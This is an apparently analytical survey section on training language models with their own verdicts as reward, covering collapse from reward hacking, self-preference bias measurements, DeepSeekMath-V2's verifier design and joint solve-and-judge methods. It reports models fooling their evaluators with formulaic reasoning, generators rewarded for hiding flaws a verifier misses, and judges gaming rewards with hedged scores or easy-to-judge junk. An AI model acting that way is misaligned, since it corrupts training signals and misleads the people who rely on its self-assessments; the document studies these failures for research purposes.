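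*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the closest match to the curve in Soft-SVeRL. Its reward is based on an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, and in one experiment the model evaluated itself. Accuracy on reasoning problems improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem, and the evaluator answered "Yes" to wrong solutions.

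That is full collapse, but it does not prove gradient coupling. A policy that learns to write formulaic text that elicits a "Yes" raises its reward by changing its solutions, which it can do with either kind of judge. To isolate the effect of shared weights, researchers would have to test the judge on the same set of wrong solutions throughout training. If it approved more of them over time, the judge itself would have become more lenient.

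Training no longer collapsed when the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for a small share of the problems, 10% in one run and 1% in another. The 1% result is surprising at first, because a policy that fooled the evaluator on all the other problems would lose only about 0.01 of its average reward.

One possible explanation applies if the training compared solutions within each problem, as GRPO does. Problems on which the evaluator approves every solution then drop out of the update, but right and wrong solutions to a problem with a known answer still get different rewards. As the evaluator makes fewer distinctions elsewhere, a larger share of the update comes from the 1% of problems with known answers. These problems could therefore matter most when the self-generated reward has stopped working.

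### The Countdown test that recovered

He et al. got more encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as its reward, and tested them on 1,000 others. Both models reached much higher accuracy with self-verification than with a reward for high average log-probability.

Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the true result, fell at around step 200. He and colleagues interpret this drop as the policy trying to exploit the judge. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. They conclude that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles and that self-verification resists reward hacking.

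The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. In terms of the earlier quantities,

$$\text{reward accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Suppose the judge approves 95% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones. Its reward accuracy is 35% when 20% of the solutions are correct, and 57.5% when half are correct, even though the judge is just as lenient. A judge can therefore approve most wrong solutions and still have a reward accuracy above 50%, and reward accuracy could recover because the policy improves rather than because the judge becomes stricter.

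The rise in correct solutions is much better evidence. A judge that approved everything would have stopped the learning, so the verdicts must have continued to separate right solutions from wrong ones to some extent. The runs ended after 500 to 600 updates, however, and with more training the policy might have learned a lasting exploit, as the self-evaluating model did.

The reward in the self-verification run probably came from the model's own verdicts, though one sentence in the paper leaves some doubt. He and colleagues write that they used the true scoring function for Countdown to compute reward scores, then list the three rewards they compared, including self-verification. This could mean that a program graded all three runs, but in that case reward accuracy for self-verification would have been 100% throughout, and it wasn't. They also plot the self-verification reward separately and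 describe it as the one used in training. The scoring function presumably supplied the reward for the run with true rewards and measured accuracy in the others.

It matters more whether the judge changed during training, which their description of the test does not make clear. They write that the model evaluates its own solutions, which fits a judge that shares the policy's weights but could also describe a frozen copy. If the judge was frozen, the test resembles the successful Countdown run by Simonds and colleagues and provides no evidence about gradient coupling. If it shared the policy's weights, the test shows that such a judge can remain useful for hundreds of updates without labelled examples or an approval penalty. The team announced its code release in March 2026 on the page that hosts Zuo and colleagues' TTRL code, so other researchers can check.

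The task may matter more than the judge's weights. To check a Countdown solution, a model only has to evaluate a short expression and see which numbers it contains. Checking an answer to a word problem usually means solving the problem again, with the same chance of making the same mistake. This would explain why careful prompts worked on Countdown while instructions to recompute failed on GSM8K.

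### Is a verdict an external reward?

He et al. expect external rewards to scale better than rewards based on votes or certainty. They define external rewards as those that come from outside mechanisms instead of the model's internal state, and they count self-verification among them. Their main examples are compilers, puzzle rules and proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs. They argue that such checkers stay equally reliable however sophisticated the model's solutions become.

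That argument holds for a program that evaluates a Countdown expression, but not for a language model that reads the expression and writes a verdict. The program's rewards would have stayed 100% accurate, while the accuracy of the model's rewards fell during the run. The rules of Countdown are external in both cases, but with self-verification the reward depends on whether a model applies them correctly.

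The classification captures a difference between verdicts and rewards based on votes or certainty. Those rewards depend on what the policy already tends to write, whereas a verdict can draw on a calculation that the policy didn't make when it wrote the solution. For example, a judge can multiply out an expression and find that a common answer is wrong, which can't be discovered by counting samples. A verdict is therefore better described as a self-generated reward that may contain new information, in an amount that depends on the judge and the task.

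Unlike the output of a program that evaluates arithmetic, a small model's verdict can depend on how the prompt is worded. He and colleagues gave the judge either a short list of checks adapted from Simonds and colleagues, or longer instructions that also told it not to attempt the puzzle itself and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base worked only with the longer version. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both, rising from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

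## Does the model come to favour its own work over that of others?

A model that approves its own wrong solution may just be bad at checking. It has self-preference bias only if it would have graded an equally wrong solution from another model more harshly. Self-training can't show which is the case, because the model normally grades only its own solutions.

### Strong models often have reason to prefer their own work

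The usual test shows a model two anonymous solutions to a problem, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own. The count can be high because the model is biased or because its solutions are better. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and its rival solves 50%, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is right on half of the problems, and in 90% of those cases it is the stronger model. A perfect judge would therefore pick the stronger model's solution in 90% of those cases without any bias.

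Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated merit from bias by using tasks with known answers, including MATH-500. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own solutions with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from a 1-billion-weight Llama to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. For the problems that only one of the two models had solved, the researchers calculated two rates:

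- The legitimate rate is how often the judge's own solution was the correct one, among the cases where the judge picked it.
- The harmful rate is how often the judge picked its own solution, among the cases where that solution was wrong and the rival's was right.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution in 55% of all comparisons, and its legitimate rate was about 97%. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own only 8% of the time, and its legitimate rate was 52%. Much of the stronger model's preference was therefore deserved. But its harmful rate was 86%, compared with 30% for Llama-3.1-8B.

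The 86% average probably overstates the problem because it gives each rival equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 100% against the five weaker rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak models seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the five rates of 100% may be based on only a few cases.

The judges in this comparison gave their verdicts without reasoning. When they reasoned first, as a self-verification judge usually does, the harmful rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B.

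### Would another model's mistake do as well?

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. On problems that a judge had got wrong, they replaced its solution with another model's wrong solution and kept the correct rival. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the solution.

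The table gives results for eight of the eleven judges on MATH-500. Each percentage is the average probability that the judge votes for the wrong solution.

| Judge | Wrong answers | Judge's own | Another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 129 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99 | 42.7 | 41.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 48.1 | 49.6 | −1.5 |
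| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 49.7 | 40.3 | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 35.7 | 38.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 49.1 | 36.7 | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |

For most judges, the apparent self-preference disappeared. Seven of the eleven were slightly more likely to vote for another model's mistake than for their own. The difference was statistically significant only for the two largest Qwen models. With eleven judges tested, the result for Qwen2.5-32B (p = 0.019) could be luck, but the result for Qwen2.5-72B (p = 0.0004) is hard to dismiss, although it comes from only 20 wrong answers.

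A better model's mistakes may also be subtler than those in the control, and so harder to reject. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only replacements from models of similar accuracy, and separately by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Both checks gave similar but less precise results.

Across reruns of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. More of the bias remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where seven of the eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict also looked less useful with the control, and it sometimes increased the bias of the Qwen models.

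This is only partly reassuring for self-training. A judge that votes for wrong solutions half the time gives poor rewards whether or not it prefers its own. But if it has no such preference, improving the rewards requires a better checker, and hiding who wrote the solution would help little.

### Measuring bias without an answer key

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to compare with, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as a "gold judgment". A model's self-preference score is the win rate it gives its own responses minus the win rate the gold judges give them. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's responses slightly more often, 54.5% of the time, so its score was −2.2 points. Human annotators agreed with the gold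 judgments on only 74 of 100 prompts, so a difference this small means little.

By this measure, bias shrinks as models grow. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wei and colleagues found the opposite trend in their harmful rate, which was highest for their largest judge. A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how both can be true. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own response is the better one, $l$ the chance that the judge picks it in those cases, and $h$ the chance that the judge picks its own response when it is worse. Then

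$$\text{excess preference} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

A strong model with $a = 0.9$, $l = 0.95$ and $h = 0.6$ has an excess preference of $0.06 - 0.045$, or 1.5 percentage points, even though it picks its own response 60% of the time when that response is worse. It looks nearly unbiased because it seldom writes the worse response, and because it sometimes rejects its own response when that response is better, which cancels most of the remaining bias. On problems hard enough that the policy is usually wrong, $h$ matters much more than the overall excess.

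*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 general prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer over an equal one in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked a designated answer from a pair written by two other models.

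| Judge | Picks its own | Picks the designated answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured the answers of others. Language models evidently have no general tendency to favour their own answers, at least on these prompts.

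The subtraction corrects for the judge's inconsistent choices, but not for general preferences for a style or length, which Yang, Hu and colleagues say it cancels. Either of the two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge makes a consistent choice. If a judge favours long answers and also writes long answers, that preference still counts as self-preference.

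Neither study included mathematics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a correctness check, because some of its grading criteria are fully objective. It reports that the bias persists even with those criteria, though grading against a rubric is much less prone to it than comparing two responses.

### What causes the bias, and would it affect training?

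Suppose a judge's score for a solution is its quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus $b$ for being the judge's own work. In ordinary self-training, every solution in a GRPO group comes from the policy, so every solution gets the bonus:

$$\big(q(y_i)+b\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(q(y_1)+b,\dots,q(y_G)+b\big) = q(y_i) - \mathrm{mean}\big(q(y_1),\dots,q(y_G)\big)$$

If every solution in the group gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels and the standard deviation doesn't change, so a judge could be strongly biased towards its own work without affecting the training. The bias matters if the group also contains other models' solutions, if the verdict is yes or no and the bonus leads the judge to approve solutions it should reject, or if some of the policy's solutions get a larger bonus than others. Whether the bonus varies depends on its cause.

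*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. In fine-tuned models, self-preference rose in proportion to the ability to recognise their own text. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary comparisons with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for inferior summaries by other models. That undermines the claim that these two models favoured themselves, but it doesn't explain the correlation in the fine-tuned models. If a policy scoring its own solutions gave a bonus to text it recognised, the bonus would be roughly the same for all of them, so it would mostly cancel when they were compared with one another.

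According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues attributes self-preference to judges favouring low-perplexity text, which is text that is predictable to the judge because its tokens have a high average log-probability. A model's own output is usually predictable to that model, so the judge would favour it even without recognising it. The style experiments in *Beyond the Surface* fit this account. After another model rewrote both responses in the same style, the bias of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4.

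This kind of bonus would not cancel, because some of a policy's solutions are more predictable than others. A bonus proportional to average log-probability is one of the certainty rewards, so it would sharpen the policy in addition to whatever effect the verdicts had.

**Shared mistakes.** A judge that makes the same errors as the policy, a problem Dash and colleagues call correlated priors, can also seem to favour its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on MATH-500 also graded more accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 across the eleven models. But most judges were fooled as easily by another model's mistakes as by their own, so what looks like favouritism in mathematics is mostly an inability to check. Shared mistakes are probably the most harmful of the causes for self-training, because they corrupt the rewards even if the judge has no preference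 for its own work.

### Does repeated self-feedback make it worse?

The early evidence comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, who define self-bias differently. For $n$ outputs, they subtract the true quality $\theta_i$ from the score $\hat\theta_i$ that the model is expected to give its own output:

$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

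A positive value means that the model overrates its own work, but not necessarily more than it overrates the work of others, because the definition involves no other model's output. In mathematics, where both scores are 0 or 1, this bias is the approval rate minus the accuracy, the gap that Zhou measured on GSM8K.

The experiment involved repeated revision, not training. A model wrote a solution, commented on it and revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did this for 100 MATH problems, and all three became more biased over the rounds. Their bias also increased when a majority vote among ten new solutions replaced the model's comments.

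The pattern was clearest in translation from Yoruba to English. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's average score for its own translations rose from −6.9 to −0.5, where 0 is perfect, while a human rater's average score barely changed, from −15.0 to −15.1. Using a larger model and giving outside feedback both limited the bias, though Xu and colleagues tested these two measures only on translation. The bias stopped growing after about five rounds in the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, but kept growing in the versions with 7 and 13 billion. When a separate model that could see a correct translation pointed out the errors, all three of the main models produced steadily better translations with less bias.

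This kind of bias can grow even if the judge stays the same. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and it approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It approves 55% overall, 5 points more than the share that are right, so the bias is 5 points. If it instead writes new solutions until it approves one, it approves every final solution and 82% of them are right, up from 50%. The bias has grown to 18 points because selecting for approval also selects the wrong solutions that the judge mistakenly approves.

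Xu and colleagues observed the same effect when a model chose the best of several translations. The bias of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. They warn that training on such selections could increase the bias further. This is plausible, but they didn't train on them.

### Judges that train along with the policy

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) did update the judge, extending the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues. Besides scoring its own responses, the model compared pairs of its own judgments and learned to write judgments like the better ones. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first learned to judge from responses that people had ranked. It then went through four rounds of training, each with 5,000 prompts, seven responses per prompt and eleven judgments per response. All four rounds trained it to write responses, but only the first two also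 trained it to judge them.

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. The judge did have a bias towards long responses, which the loop could amplify. To keep responses from growing every round, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring ones. The model also preferred longer judgments, so they discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

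The judge was tested by comparing its rankings with those of people and of GPT-4. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it agreed with them better than a judge from the ordinary self-rewarding loop did, but that the improvements slowed in later rounds, probably because the model's responses had become less like human writing. Such tests can reveal that a judge is drifting, but they can show a growing preference for its own work only if they also include equally good work from other models.

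In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked grading errors during reinforcement learning, using a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and synthetic arithmetic problems. With self-generated rewards, the errors accumulated and shifted towards rewarding wrong solutions. The team also trained with true rewards that they had deliberately corrupted, and found that rewarding wrong solutions did more damage than failing to reward right ones when the total amount of error was the same. Verdicts depended less on the policy's confidence than votes did, but they could still depend on it strongly when the solution was wrong.

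These runs show that a model can increasingly overrate its own answers during training on mathematics. Tan and colleagues compared the rewards only with the correct answers, so the runs don't show whether the model also came to prefer its own work to that of other models. Part of the increase in overrating may again come from selection rather than a change in the judge.

### What a direct test would look like

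Researchers have observed sharpening directly by following a policy's answers from one update to the next. No published work seems to have measured self-preference bias before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 2026 paper on rubrics predicts that the bias will accelerate reward hacking, but leaves the study of reward models to future work.

Comparisons between finished models don't settle whether training on self-generated rewards strengthens or weakens a model's preference for its own work. *Beyond the Surface* reports a bias of 25.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 for the instruction-tuned version. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a slightly stronger preference for its own answers in the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B (0.124) than in the ordinary version (0.090). Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on self-generated rewards. Sharpening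 makes a policy's solutions more predictable to it, which should increase any bonus for familiar text. But a policy that gets better at mathematics may also get better at checking, which could reduce the bias.

An experiment could test this as follows.

1. Train a policy on its own verdicts and save its weights at regular intervals. Train identical copies with an answer key, with a frozen judge and with a random reward.
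2. Have each saved version solve the same problems, and collect solutions from several unrelated models of similar ability.
3. Pair each of the policy's solutions with an outside solution to the same problem. Both must be right, or both must be wrong with the same final answer, and they should be similar in length and format. The reasoning needs checking too, since a right answer can hide a Miracle Step.
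4. Have every saved version judge every pair in both orders, including pairs with solutions from earlier and later versions of the policy.

The last step separates changes in the judge from changes in the solutions. Let $P(j,s)$ be how often the judge from step $j$ prefers solutions that the policy wrote at step $s$ to the matched outside solutions. The growth in self-preference by step $t$ is then

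$$D = \big[P(t,t) - P(0,t)\big] - \big[P(t,0) - P(0,0)\big]$$

Suppose the starting judge prefers the policy's early solutions 50% of the time and its late ones 55% of the time, while the trained judge prefers them 52% and 65% of the time. The trained judge's rate is then 10 points higher on late solutions and 2 points higher on early ones, so $D$ is $10 - 2 = 8$ points. Late solutions may appeal more to any judge, but that raises both judges' rates and cancels in the subtraction. $D$ therefore measures the trained judge's extra preference for the trained policy's work.

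A positive $D$ could still arise if training shifts the policy and the judge towards the same style, for example if the policy comes to write shorter solutions and the judge comes to prefer them. Repeating the test after an outside model has rewritten all the solutions in one style would show how much of the preference depends on style. The judges should also grade each solution alone, since self-verification rewards usually work that way. The test could then compare the judges' approval rate for the policy's wrong solutions with their rate for matched wrong solutions from other models.

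The test needs many more wrong answers than a strong model produces on MATH-500. With 1,000 pairs for each of the four percentages, the standard error of $D$ is about 3 points if the percentages are independent, so a change of less than about 6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If $D$ rises after training with self-verification but not after training with the answer key, self-grading is the likely cause. If it rises equally after both, the cause is more likely to be an effect of all such training, such as making the policy's writing more uniform.

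## Can a model be trained to grade its own proofs reliably?

Most of the judges described so far were given grading instructions but were not trained to grade. Training a judge requires examples of correct verdicts. An answer key can supply these for problems with a final answer, but people have to supply them for proofs, at least at first.

The most complete attempt is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and grades them. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in November 2025. Experts gave its proofs very high grades. The reliability of the model's own grades is less clear, because several of the main measurements came from its own grader.

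### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

The team used these grades to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

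$$1-|s'-s|$$

This reward depends on the score but not on the list of flaws. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, experts also graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported by an invented flaw earns little or nothing.

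With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier graded that quality, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so some of the rise could come from analyses that satisfy the meta-verifier without being better. Expert grades for the same analyses would show how much, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

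### What does admitting a flaw earn?

A proof generator can be a poor judge of its own work even when its verifier is good. Without training in self-assessment, DeepSeek's generator tended to pass its own flawed proofs, although it could repair them when the verifier pointed out the errors.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$ and grades the quality of the assessment, $m$, between 0 and 1. If the generator gave itself the score $s'$ and used the right format, the reward is

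$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table assumes that an assessment with the right score also gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives the same score | Generator claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator's self-assessment identifies the flaw and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Repairing the proof earns far more. The self-assessment reward also helps on problems that are too hard for the generator. If every proof in a GRPO group scores 0, the proof scores alone give the policy nothing to learn from, but an accurate self-assessment still earns more than a false one.

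The generator earns more reward by giving the likelier verdict than by reporting its doubt accurately. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. If we ignore $m$, the second term of the reward averages 0.144 for a self-score of 1, 0.12 for 0.5, and 0.096 for 0. The generator therefore does best by calling the proof perfect, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time.

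The reward also measures the generator's honesty by its agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that claims a perfect proof can earn 1. Training can therefore teach the generator to overlook flaws that the verifier misses. Shao and colleagues don't compare their generator with one trained without the self-assessment term, so the size of the term's contribution is unknown.

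### Shared weights and automatic labels

In each round, the team first trains the verifier, then copies its weights to start the generator and trains the generator on the verifier's scores. The two sets of weights are separate at this stage, which removes the gradient coupling that causes always-yes collapse. The two models' priors are still correlated, though, because the generator starts as a copy of the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model fine-tuned on selected outputs of the previous round to both write and grade proofs.

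Human labels enter at the start, through the expert grades for proofs and for analyses. As the proofs got harder to check, the team gave its annotators several of the verifier's analyses to work from. In the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced the annotators:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks that report several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
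3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the label is 1. The procedure discards unclear cases or leaves them to experts.

These are pseudo-labels, though more careful than a single verdict. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

Repeating the analysis helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 53%. If the verifier never recognises a certain kind of error, the procedure gives the proof the label 1, and the next verifier learns to approve that error. Two rounds may be too few for such mistakes to build up, so the success of the last two rounds doesn't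 show that the procedure could run indefinitely without experts.

### Which results did experts grade?

DeepSeek's own verifier graded two of the main experiments. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, it rated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. That comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because only that model had been trained to score well with this kind of verifier.

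The second experiment used 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The generator wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it, making up to eight attempts. The verifier's scores rose with the number of attempts, and the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can tell good proofs from flawed ones. The result does show that the generator can predict the verifier's scores, but it had been trained to do so.

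Experts graded the competition results, which came from a much larger search. For each problem, the final generator wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Writing and checking therefore shared all their weights at this stage, but the weights were no longer changing.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
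|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 118 out of 120 |

The best human score on that Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the system on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. On the easier half, DeepSeek's system beat the Google DeepMind system that won gold at the 2025 IMO, and on the harder half it came close.

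These grades show that the system can prove hard problems correctly, and they give some evidence about how well it judges proofs. All 20 fully solved competition problems had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the other four the generator typically identified the real flaws. Even if no flawed proof passed, 20 correct approvals out of 20 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Passing 64 analyses is also a much stricter test than the single verdict used during training.

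### Learning to check with an answer key

For problems with a final answer, researchers can train a model to grade solutions without help from experts. They can use the answer key to check whether a solution is right, and therefore whether the model graded it correctly. Three groups tried this in different ways on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, read the verdict from a single probability. After the model finishes a solution, they look at the probability it gives to one unused token $z$ as the next token and compute

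$$r_{\text{self}} = 0.1\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y) + 23\big)$$

The constant 23 reflects the starting model's probability for this token, which is about $10^{-10}$ after any solution. Training pushes the score towards 1 after a correct solution and 0 after a wrong one. Even at a score of 1, the token's probability is only about two in a million, so the model almost never writes it, and learning to grade barely affects the model's other text. The verdict requires one extra token instead of a whole written judgment.

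In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions. A model solved problems, its solutions were labelled using an answer key, and it was rewarded only for judging them correctly. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would earn no more than guessing.

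In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) had the model write the solution and the verdict in one response, with one reward for both:

| Solution | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

This reward favours approving solutions. If a solution has probability $q$ of being right, calling it correct earns $q$ on average, and calling it incorrect earns $0.25 + 0.25q$. Rejecting it earns more only when $q$ is below one third.

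The next table compares each method with ordinary answer-key training on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are averages over five or six mathematics tests.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with self-checking | Verdicts, ordinary training | Verdicts, with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSeR | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
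| Judging only | 38.9 | 38.4 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| FABSVer | 41.7 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 73.7 |

The verdict scores can't be compared between rows. LaSeR's score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on right solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything gets zero. The score for the judging-only model is its accuracy on solutions by a different model. FABSVer's score is plain accuracy on the model's own solutions, which a judge can raise without checking them. If FABSVer's 7-billion-weight model had approved everything on the tests where most of its solutions were right and rejected everything on the others, it would have scored 68.1%. Its actual score was about 6 points higher. The 1.5-billion-weight version judged 91.7% of its AIME solutions correctly, but only 4.6% of those solutions were right, so rejecting them all would have scored 95.4%.

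In FABSVer's comparison, the model trained only to solve problems got 41.7% of them right and judged 46.6% of its solutions correctly, compared with the 41.7% it would have scored by approving every solution. Learning to solve problems evidently left it with little ability to notice its own mistakes. LaSeR's comparison supports this. When a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on answers received more of the same training, its verdict score fell from 43.3 to 38.8.

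The improvements in solving are small. Yang, Liu and colleagues gained 0.9 points. FABSVer's lead comes partly from a separate change, which was to reset the reference model for the KL penalty every four passes through the data. Without the resets, its accuracy was 42.6%.

The judging-only result is more surprising, because a model that was never rewarded for a right answer solved about as many problems as one that was, while writing about a quarter as many tokens. But Chen and colleagues don't list the untrained model's scores next to the trained ones, and the untrained scores may not have been much lower on every test. Pan and colleagues list 73.8% on MATH for the untrained model, compared with 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to judge. The settings differ, so this only suggests that the two trained models may have scored similarly partly because neither kind of training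 had much effect. Alternating between the two kinds gave the best average, 40.3%.

All three methods improve a judge while an answer key is available. Self-training would need the judge to stay reliable on problems without an answer key, which these experiments barely test. Pan and colleagues leave this to future work. LaSeR feeds its score back into training, but weights it at 10%, against 90% for the answer key. When its developers tried the method on general reasoning questions, the verdict score was only 65% to 70%, and adding it to the reward made the model worse, so they left it out.

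### How joint training goes wrong

A model that learns to solve problems and judge its own answers at the same time can make the judging easier instead of getting better at it. Pan and colleagues saw a mild case of this early in training, when their models called nearly all of their own answers correct but still earned more reward for their verdicts because more of the answers were right. The models learned to spot errors only later, once the gains in their accuracy at solving problems slowed.

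Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two more serious loops in *V1*. They trained a model to write programs and to score pairs of them, and used test cases to determine which programs worked.

A judge can play it safe by giving every solution a middling score, so that it is never badly wrong. Under a reward of $1-|v-y|$, where $v$ is the judge's score and $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A judge that can't tell the programs apart earns the same average by guessing 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't favor guessing over a score of 0.5. Singh and colleagues reward the judge only if its score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a confident guess still earns 0.5 on average.

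DeepSeek's verifier has the same kind of reward, so it could also earn at least half of the maximum by giving every proof 0.5. The meta-verifier should prevent this, since the verifier must identify a real minor flaw to justify a score of 0.5.

A model rewarded for judging its own programs can earn that reward by writing blank or obviously wrong ones, which are easy to judge. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

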